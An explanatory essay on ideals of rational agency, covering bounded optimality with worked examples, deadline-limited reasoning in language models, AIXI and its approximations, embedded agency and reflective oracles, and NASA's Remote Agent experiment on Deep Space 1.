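Russell and Subramanian call this program *calculatively rational*. It eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started computing, but they suggest that it may take 10^50 times too long. *Perfect rationality* requires the best action at every instant, given the percepts so far. Each agent function f has a value V(f, E), its expected score over the set of environments E that the designer has in mind, and a perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value. Usually no program on M can carry out that function, because the comparison isn't limited to functions that M can implement.

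Language models provide a recent example of calculative rationality. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep running while the model thinks. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, so the results would not depend on the hardware. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with plenty of time per move and 0.05 under the greatest time pressure. In Snake, it hit a wall while following a sensible plan for a position the snake had already left.

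An obvious remedy is for the agent to decide how long to think. The statistician I. J. Good described an ideal version, in which the agent picks the best computation for each decision after counting the cost of computing. Russell and Subramanian object that picking the best computation also takes computing, often more than the original problem. *Bounded optimality*, their own standard, avoids the difficulty by comparing whole programs, each of which is already charged for any time it spends deciding how to think. The bounded-optimal program is

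l_opt = the program l, among all those that M can run, with the highest V(Agent(l, M), E).

A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not say which.

### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

They can name the best program for a much simpler machine, which runs a fixed list of decision rules. Each rule takes a known time and has a known quality, the expected score of the action it recommends. When a signal announces the deadline, the machine acts on the best rule that has finished. Suppose there are three rules:

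- a quick one, with quality 0.2, which takes 2 seconds;
- a medium one, with quality 0.5, which takes 5 seconds;
- a slow one, with quality 0.7, which takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three in order, the quick rule finishes after 2 seconds, the medium rule after 7, and the slow rule would finish after 14, which is always too late. A deadline in the first 2 seconds earns nothing. A deadline between 2 and 7 seconds has probability 0.5 and earns 0.2, and a later one has probability 0.3 and earns 0.5. The list is therefore worth

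0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The medium rule alone is worth exactly as much. It finishes after 5 seconds, and half of all deadlines come later than that, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the quick rule first gives the machine an answer to act on between 2 and 5 seconds, but it delays the better answer from 5 seconds to 7, and the gain and the loss cancel. If the quick rule took only one second, running it first would raise the value to 0.30.

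Russell and Subramanian prove that the machine never needs to run a worse rule after a better one, so seven programs cover all the cases worth considering. A faster machine changes their ranking:

| Rules, in order | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| quick | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| quick, medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
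| quick, slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| quick, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.435 |

A list of rules can be better than a single rule only when the deadline is uncertain. If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single rule for which quality minus c times run time is highest.

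### The simulated sorter

A mail sorter's deadline is the arrival of the next letter. In 1992, Bernhard Boser and colleagues described a real sorter that read addresses with a single neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed, without training the networks, that one running for t seconds reads an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. Beyond about six seconds, extra time barely improves accuracy.

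A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and a misrouted one scores 0. The sorter can also send a letter to a reject bin, which earns a fixed score in between. Rejecting takes no time, so every program starts with rejection as the default, and an early arrival leads to a rejected letter instead of a jam. The overall score combines accuracy, the share of rejected letters and speed.

The simulation compared the best list of networks with three programs that each used one network: the best single network, the network whose run time equaled the average gap between letters, and the network that finished in time for 90% of letters. The best list and the best single network both scored highest at about 6 letters a minute, where the list scored about 7% higher. The gain required no extra hardware and came partly from rejecting fewer letters, because a short network had usually finished even when a longer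 one had not.

The two rules of thumb failed in different conditions. Aiming to finish 90% of the time worked poorly when letters arrived three seconds apart or less. Matching the run time to the average gap worked for very fast mail but fell far behind once the average gap exceeded five seconds, because the extra time hardly made the readings more accurate. In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap at 20 seconds but made the arrivals less regular. The list's score hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

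The figures of 6 letters and 7% depend on the assumed accuracy curve and on how the score weighs speed against mistakes. The model also leaves out whoever handles the reject bin. A rejected letter still has to reach its address, presumably with help from a postal worker, but the mathematics represents that work only through the score for rejection. If the designer raises that score, the best program rejects more letters. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore depend heavily on people if the performance measure gives a high enough score for passing work to them.

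### Is the best program worth looking for?

Finding the best program for a task may be harder than the task itself. The 40 networks can form about 1.1 trillion lists, each in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by building a table of the best list that ends with each network at each second, which takes on the order of 1.3 million steps. This works because the lists are simple. They concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger space of programs, and they offer no method for chess.

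The economist Reinhard Selten had a more basic objection to optimizing with limited time. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) reports that he considered such optimization logically impossible for unfamiliar problems because it leads to an infinite regress. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem must spend time finding a method, but must first decide how much time to spend finding it, and before that how much time to spend deciding, and so on. Selten also insisted that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints."

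The regress is a serious problem for an agent that tries to optimize its own thinking as it goes. Under bounded optimality, the agent avoids this problem because it only runs a program that the designer optimized beforehand, without having to finish before the next letter arrived. But designers also have limited time, so for an unfamiliar task there may be no practical way to find the program that fits the definition.

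Designers can sometimes get close to the best program by learning rules from examples. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best possible rule with its run time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within 0.01 of the true value, the resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best one. This holds with high probability, but only for their simple machine and only if the designer already knows the run times and the distribution of deadlines.

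A second difficulty is that the standard depends on the machine. In the table above, doubling the speed turns the slow rule from a poor choice into one of the best, so a proof of bounded optimality might no longer hold after a hardware upgrade.

Russell and Subramanian respond with a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The same k must work for all sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms by how their run times grow.

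Under the weaker standard, a single program can handle many deadlines. The designer finds a good program for a deadline of 1 second, another for 2 seconds, another for 4, and so on, and runs them one after another. A machine four times as fast is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline. One factor of two covers the time spent on the earlier programs, and the other covers deadlines that fall between two powers of two.

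With the three rules above, this universal program runs the quick rule twice and then the slow rule. On the machine that is four times as fast, it has the slow rule's answer after 2.75 seconds and is worth 0.5525, more than double the 0.25 of the best program on the original machine. But running only the slow rule on the faster machine would be worth 0.5775. The weaker standard is useful in theory for showing that a design is sound up to a constant factor in speed, but a post office can't use it to choose the best program for the machine it has.

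### Language models on a deadline

The same choice between a quick answer and a slow one now arises with language models, which can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, names bounded optimality as a precursor of current work on how much a model should compute. In Zhang's invented example, a system reads a passage as it arrives and learns the question only at the end. With 3.5 seconds of processor time, it can index the whole passage and always answer in time. With 2.75 seconds, it cannot finish the full index, and the best remaining policy is to guess the question in advance, which succeeds 60% of the time.

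The closest modern counterpart to the mail sorter is an experiment on simulated laboratory samples. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject each sample, and late answers defaulted to rejection. Reasoning before answering scored 0.123 more per decision than answering directly when the time limit was 60 seconds, but only 0.005 more when it was 2.1 seconds.

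Their results also reveal a weakness in the 1995 model. Russell and Subramanian's rules always take the same time, so the value of a single rule is its quality multiplied by its chance of finishing. But a language model takes longer on some questions than on others. In a further test of 1,200 new samples with a 2.1-second deadline, 45% of the reasoned answers arrived in time. Counting late answers as if they had arrived in time, reasoned answers were worth an average of 0.16 more than rejecting the sample. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. The model had reasoned longest where reasoning was most valuable, so the on-time answers were worth only about 0.05 each, while the late ones would have been worth about 0.25. When Barazandeh and colleagues compared only similar samples, the prediction fell to 0.047, which was still twice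 the actual gain.

They also tried a version of the sorter's list in which they requested a direct answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and used the reasoned one if it arrived in time. On recorded answers, this beat the better single mode by only 0.0077 per decision, averaged over five deadlines, and cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live trial was inconclusive. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 cut the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline from 79% to 1%. So for a shared server, the "machine" in the definition has to include the other users.

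Another approach is to train the model under the time limits it will face. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model on the games Frogger and Snake. If the model hasn't finished reasoning when an action is due, it produces a null action, as in Russell and Subramanian's definitions. The games started slow and gradually sped up during training, and the model saw each new position while it was still reasoning. A model trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed, while the model trained under time limits lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones. This method searches for a good program for particular conditions, but it doesn't prove that the result is the best one.

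Other researchers penalize the model for each token instead of setting a deadline, as with a fixed penalty per second. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and subtracted a penalty for length. Their models produced 23–45% fewer tokens than with two standard methods, with equal or better accuracy. A model trained this way is tied to one penalty size. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a separate predictor to estimate, from the model's internal states, how good its answer is now and how good it would become with more reasoning. A simple stopping rule uses those estimates, and only that rule needs adjusting when the penalty changes.

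Models show some of this adaptation without any penalty for computation. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models which two of several variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables and switched to eliminating candidates when there were many, except on problems where elimination helps little. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that efficient use of resources emerges by itself. The results show that the models adjust their effort and strategy to the task, but a program can do this and still be far from the best available.

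Dividing a budget among several problems is harder. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models exams in which all the questions shared one token budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, almost regardless of how many points each was worth. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with six problems at a time on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which have since been superseded. In 71 of 72 comparisons, the model scored lower than it would have with the best division of the budget, as calculated from its results on each problem alone.

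The ideal division uses records that no model has at the start of the contest, so a model that falls short of it doesn't show that a better feasible program exists. A fairer test compared the models' choices with fixed scheduling rules that could run during the contest. For three models under a tight limit on actions, at least one rule scored higher on average than the model's own choices in six of nine combinations of model and subject. No rule was best in every subject.

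## AIXI: an agent defined by an equation that no computer can run

Unlike bounded optimality, which seeks the best program for a particular machine, AIXI is defined without reference to any machine. Marcus Hutter introduced it in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as a single equation that gives an action for every possible history. It is therefore only an agent function. Hutter assumes unlimited computing power and an environment that follows some computable rule, possibly with an element of chance, but nothing else about the environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) writes that there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

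### The equation

In cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a number rₜ called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter expects people to supply the rewards eventually, because they will want to decide what counts as good. Those people, like any agent's owner, are part of the environment, so the equation doesn't specify whether a person has to score every action.

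The agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so AIXI considers every program that could describe it. These programs run on a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program, which is called the *reference machine*. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts, so it is a hypothesis about how the environment works. AIXI drops every program whose output conflicts with the history so far and gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is also the probability that a series of fair coin tosses would produce the program. Ray Solomonoff used this preference for short programs in his 1964 theory of prediction, and researchers call such a set of weights a *universal prior*.

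AIXI then looks ahead over the next m cycles. It adds up the reward in every possible future, weights each future by the programs that would produce it, and assumes that it will also choose the best action in each later cycle. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the whole rule in one line:

aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each "max" picks the best action for one cycle, and the Σ after it sums over the percepts that might follow. The last Σ sums over the programs that would print exactly those percepts. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest result.

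Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. The agent can go left or right, and one cycle remains.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under the 3-bit program (weight 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| Reward under the 5-bit program (weight 0.2) | 0 | 2 |
| Expected reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |

AIXI goes left. Now suppose there is another cycle after all, and going left has just earned a reward of 0. The 3-bit program predicted 1, so AIXI drops it, leaving all the weight on the 5-bit program. Going left is now worth 0 and going right is worth 2, so AIXI goes right.

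Looking further ahead can make AIXI experiment. Suppose instead that left gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while right gives 0 under the short program and 3 under the long one. With one cycle remaining, left is better, by 1 to 0.6. With three cycles remaining, always going left gives a total of 3. Going right once reveals which program is correct, and choosing the better action afterward gives an expected total of 0.8 × (0 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 3) = 3.4, so AIXI goes right first. With two cycles remaining, both plans have an expected total of 2.

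### What Hutter proved, and the choice of reference machine

AIXI's predictions improve quickly. If the shortest description of the true environment has K bits, the expected squared errors in the predictions add up to at most K × ln 2, however long the agent runs. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 693, so the errors must shrink toward zero. But this guarantee covers only the consequences of actions that the agent takes, so AIXI may never find out what reward an untried action would have brought.

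Hutter also proved that AIXI is optimal in two senses. It is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments using the same weights as AIXI.

Both results mean less than they seemed to. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a text depends on its language. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, which adds only a constant to the number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no similar bound limits the effect of the reference machine on AIXI.

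For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can build a reference machine that favors an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards are scaled so that an agent's future is worth between 0 and 1, and this environment has 100 times the weight of all the normal alternatives together. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so AIXI will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the punishing environment and the normal ones produce the same percepts until the agent departs from the policy.

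If the task is to predict bits, for example, the favored policy might get only every third bit right. AIXI would keep following it and do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter title one of their results "Some AIXIs are Stupid". They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, since for each policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes other policies. The intelligence measure doesn't solve the problem either, because its weights also depend on a reference machine.

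Leike and Hutter agree that the machine in their example is unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator from ordinary machines doesn't exclude this machine, since it needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The result undermines the claim that AIXI is "unbiased", though it doesn't show that AIXI would behave badly on a reasonable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

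The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores more, and its average performance approaches the best available in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where even the best available performance may be very poor.

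### How far out of reach it is

To use the equation, a computer would have to find every program that fits the history. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and Turing's halting proof means no computer can identify them all. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no reference machine avoids this problem.

Suppose some program could compute AIXI's actions. A programmer could then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following the prediction. But this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with some fixed positive weight, so the expected value of departing from the prediction is always at least that weight. AIXI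 would eventually depart from the prediction, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Leike and Hutter also ask whether a computer could approach AIXI's choices. A function is *limit computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should meet this standard, because otherwise it can't guide practical work. Solomonoff's predictions meet it, but on some reference machines Hutter's original version of AIXI for an unlimited lifetime does not, even if the agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best.

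The original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives almost no reward and the environment continues, the original formula ranks the second higher. Leike and Hutter count all rewards and accept actions whose value is within a small margin of the best, which gives a limit-computable agent. Exact ties are hard to detect, so without the margin an approximation might keep switching between two equally good plans, such as the two worth exactly 2 in the two-cycle game above.

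### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, limits the competition to programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and claims a minimum future reward. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Check every string up to a set length to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never claims too much.
2. Keep the programs with such a proof that are no longer than l bits.
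3. In each cycle, run all of them for up to t steps. A program that runs out of time counts as claiming 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

No program within the limits that has a short enough proof can justify a higher claim. Each cycle takes about 2^l × t steps. With l = 100 bits, roughly the length of a 13-letter word, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. At a millionth of a second per program, a single cycle would take about 3 million times the age of the universe. Checking the proofs beforehand would take even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

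AIXItl excludes programs that act well but lack a proof that they do. It also takes 2^l times as long to run as the programs it outperforms, so a machine that can run those programs can't feasibly run AIXItl. A poor choice of reference machine can still make it fail. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a universal prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

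### A version that plays Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on an ordinary workstation. It is named after the two methods that replace the parts of the equation that no computer can calculate.

*Context tree weighting* (CTW) replaces the set of all programs with a set of trees, each of which predicts the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. Under one tree, for example, the next bit is probably 1 if the last bit was 1, and otherwise depends on the bit before that. CTW combines the predictions of all trees up to a set depth and gives simpler trees more weight, as AIXI does with shorter programs. The time to process a new percept doesn't grow with the length of the history.

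*Monte Carlo tree search* (MC) replaces the sum over all futures. In tic-tac-toe there are 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking ahead nine cycles covers about 10^47 combinations, not counting rewards. The program uses its learned model to simulate a few hundred or a few thousand futures, concentrating on the promising ones.

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine games without telling it the rules. It played mostly at random at first and gradually made fewer random moves. They then switched off the random moves and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. On eight of the games, it came close to the best possible performance:

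| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

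In Tiger, one door hides a pot of gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that loses the player 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, while opening one after two matching reports gains about 6.7. A player who listens until one door has two more reports of the tiger than the other averages about 1.08 points per cycle. The program scored 1.12, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

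The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best response is to play scissors until scissors loses to rock, then play paper. This earns an average of a quarter of a point per round, as the program did.

The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The program could see only nearby walls and any ghosts or food in its line of sight, and it got faint clues to other food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

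MC-AIXI-CTW lacks AIXI's generality. It does badly in any environment that it can't predict from a limited number of recent bits, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Because it looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, it also lacked AIXI's way of deciding when to experiment and relied on random moves instead. Besides starting the program, people chose the depth of the trees, the lookahead and the rate of random moves separately for each game.

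Despite increases in computing power, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes approximations of AIXI as impractical and notes that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents another route to a universal agent, called AIQI, which predicts the total reward that will follow an action without first modeling the environment. AIQI rounds each total down to one of M levels, so with ten levels a total of 0.37 becomes 0.3.

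### An agent outside its world

Even with unlimited computing power, a real machine would differ from AIXI, because the equation places the agent outside its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives percepts from it. A real computer is part of its environment, so its own actions can overheat it, unplug it or rewrite its program. The closest AIXI comes to representing its own death is an environment that stops producing percepts.

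Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game and affects it only through the controls. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI *dualistic*, and they divide the problem of understanding Emmy into four parts:

- **Decision theory:** how to compare possible actions when the agent and its choice are part of the world it is reasoning about.
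- **Embedded world-models:** how to model a world that is larger than the agent and contains it.
- **Robust delegation:** how to build a successor, or modify oneself, without losing the original goal.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole.

The most direct fix is to make AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts, treating both as one sequence produced by one set of laws. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result *joint AIXI* in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no earlier detailed analysis of it.

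They tested the idea on a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI always keeps a fixed share of its weight on the hypothesis that the reward copies the action. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right reward, even though the reward has always matched the action. Hypotheses in ordinary AIXI keep their weight by predicting percepts, while those in joint AIXI must also predict the agent's actions. A hypothesis that predicts every reward correctly can therefore lose weight in joint AIXI because it fails to predict the actions.

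However, the result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no program can compute the sequence that causes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

A simple change called *normalization* fixes the problem in this environment. Some programs stop before printing another symbol, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If the predictor gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, 0.3 is missing. Normalization divides both numbers by their sum, 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. With this change, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in every computable environment without randomness, whatever actions the agent takes. It is an open question whether the same holds for environments with randomness.

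### Agents that predict themselves

Even with normalization, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses can't include a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, remove this mismatch between agent and environment.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than one half. It answers at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold, which avoids a contradiction when a program asks about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, this program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

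With such an oracle, AIXI belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so it can treat a world containing AIXI as an ordinary hypothesis. A limit-computable reflective oracle also exists, so a program could approach this agent's behavior over time. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory applies to a self-improving machine.

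*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that reflective oracles also solve the copying problem. The predictor receives a sequence in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The proof compares it with a rival that predicts the repetition at even positions and copies the predictor's own probabilities everywhere else. Because the oracle makes this rival one of the predictor's hypotheses, the rival's total advantage can't exceed a constant set by the length of its description. If that constant is 50 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 50 times. The guarantee also holds for rules that only limit the probability of the next bit, so in this setting it covers environments with randomness.

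Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes how the agent plans. The agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts how it will behave later and chooses the best next action given that prediction, instead of searching through long plans. This works only if its hypotheses about itself include an optimal policy, which reflective oracles can ensure.

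*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles for worlds that contain several agents. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents. The agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

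This changes its behavior in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational choice because it earns more points whatever the other agent does. But an agent facing its exact copy expects the copy to make the same choice, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score whenever the probability that the agents' choices match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

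They also see a resemblance to current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which likewise predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. Their ideal agent can predict itself well in the long run, but unlike current agents, it has no memory limit, no deadline and no parts that can break. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further with a model in which the agent is only bits on the environment's own tape, which the environment can overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

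## Remote Agent: software in command of a spacecraft in 1999

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took command of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe on its way to an asteroid, for about a day and then for another six hours. It used a model of its world to work out which actions would bring about a desired result, as AIXI does, but unlike AIXI it had to run on a 20-megahertz computer and control hardware that could break. Two NASA centers, Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), began developing it in 1995, at a total cost of about $8 million. They planned to make it part of the probe's regular flight software, but in March 1997 the project switched to software from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission and cut Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days.

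### Goals instead of timed commands

Engineers usually control a spacecraft with a *sequence*, a list of timed commands. A large team on the ground writes every sequence and checks it against all the known constraints. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues), operators instead tell Remote Agent what to achieve in a given period and leave the individual commands to the software, because they don't know the exact conditions on board. The project's final report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), lists only two goals for the flight: to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position, and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

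Operators could also keep more of the work for themselves. Remote Agent had six levels of autonomy:

| Level | The ground team prepares | The onboard planner | The onboard executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single commands, sent in real time | does nothing | does nothing |
| 2 | a sequence of commands | does nothing | runs the sequence |
| 3 | a complete plan | does nothing | runs the plan |
| 4 | a complete plan, sent as goals | checks it and passes it on | runs the plan |
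| 5 | a plan with some goals left open | completes it | runs the plan |
| 6 | goals | makes the plan | runs the plan |

### From one goal to single commands

The Remote Agent program had three main parts. The *planner* turned goals into a schedule of tasks, the *executive* turned tasks into commands, and a diagnosis module called *Livingstone* worked out the hardware's state. Each part combined a general-purpose reasoning method with an abstract model of the spacecraft, so engineers would mainly have to write new models to use Remote Agent on another mission.

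The goal of an hour's navigation a day led to single commands as follows:

1. The planner's model specifies that finding the probe's position requires pictures of certain asteroids. The planner asks the navigation software which ones to use.
2. It schedules a task to take the pictures. The model doesn't allow pictures while the engine is running, and the camera must point at the asteroid throughout. If the probe is facing another way, the planner adds a turn.
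3. The executive breaks the picture-taking task into commands to the camera, and checks that the camera stays on. If the camera is off, the executive sends a command to switch on its power.
4. Livingstone registers that command and predicts what the sensors should now show. If the readings match, the executive carries on.

If the readings don't match, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of faults that would explain them. Suppose the executive switches a device off and the current drops, but the switch's sensor still reads "on". Either the sensor has failed, or the switch is stuck and the current reading is wrong. If each part fails independently one time in 1,000, the first explanation is about 1,000 times more likely. Livingstone then suggests a repair, such as sending the command again or resetting a device. If no repair works, the executive discards the plan, puts the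 spacecraft in a standby state and requests a new plan from the planner that allows for the fault.

Remote Agent's designers deliberately left much out of its models. A switch can stick because its driver failed or because too much current welded it shut, but Livingstone's model had only "stuck on" and "stuck off", since the cause made no difference to the repair. Every component that could fail also had an "unknown" state for unforeseen behavior. Even with such simple models, the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, so each plan had to include time for making the next one.

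### "Not qualitatively different"

Bernard and colleagues wrote that Remote Agent's autonomous behavior was "not qualitatively different from that displayed by conventional fault protection or attitude control". Fault protection is the software that responds to breakdowns, and attitude control keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way. Both already choose commands based on the spacecraft's current state, without waiting for an operator. In discussing risk, they argued that engineers could test Remote Agent and predict its behavior within limits, as they did with existing software.

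This description fits the executive and Livingstone, but it fits the planner less well. After most faults, a conventional spacecraft makes itself safe and waits for the ground team to correct the problem. Remote Agent could assemble a sequence of commands that nobody had reviewed and continue the mission. According to the same report, onboard planning was the part that troubled mission operators most, and giving a spacecraft goals was very far from the traditional approach.

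The project kept the conventional fault protection running and let Remote Agent react to problems slightly sooner. If Remote Agent took too long to solve one, fault protection would shut the agent down and take over. Ground controllers could also disable Remote Agent with a single command. The agent controlled only some of the probe's functions, including the ion engine, the camera and the direction the probe pointed.

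### The flight, day by day

The team had planned a 12-hour test using a plan made on the ground, followed by a six-day test with onboard planning. In March 1999 the project asked the team to leave the camera on, because of concerns about temperature, and limited the engine to 12 hours of thrust so that the probe would reach its asteroid in July. The team shortened the six-day test to two days. On May 6, before Remote Agent had started, an onboard problem forced the probe into a safe mode. Recovery and preparations for the asteroid left only one week for the experiment, so the project skipped the 12-hour test.

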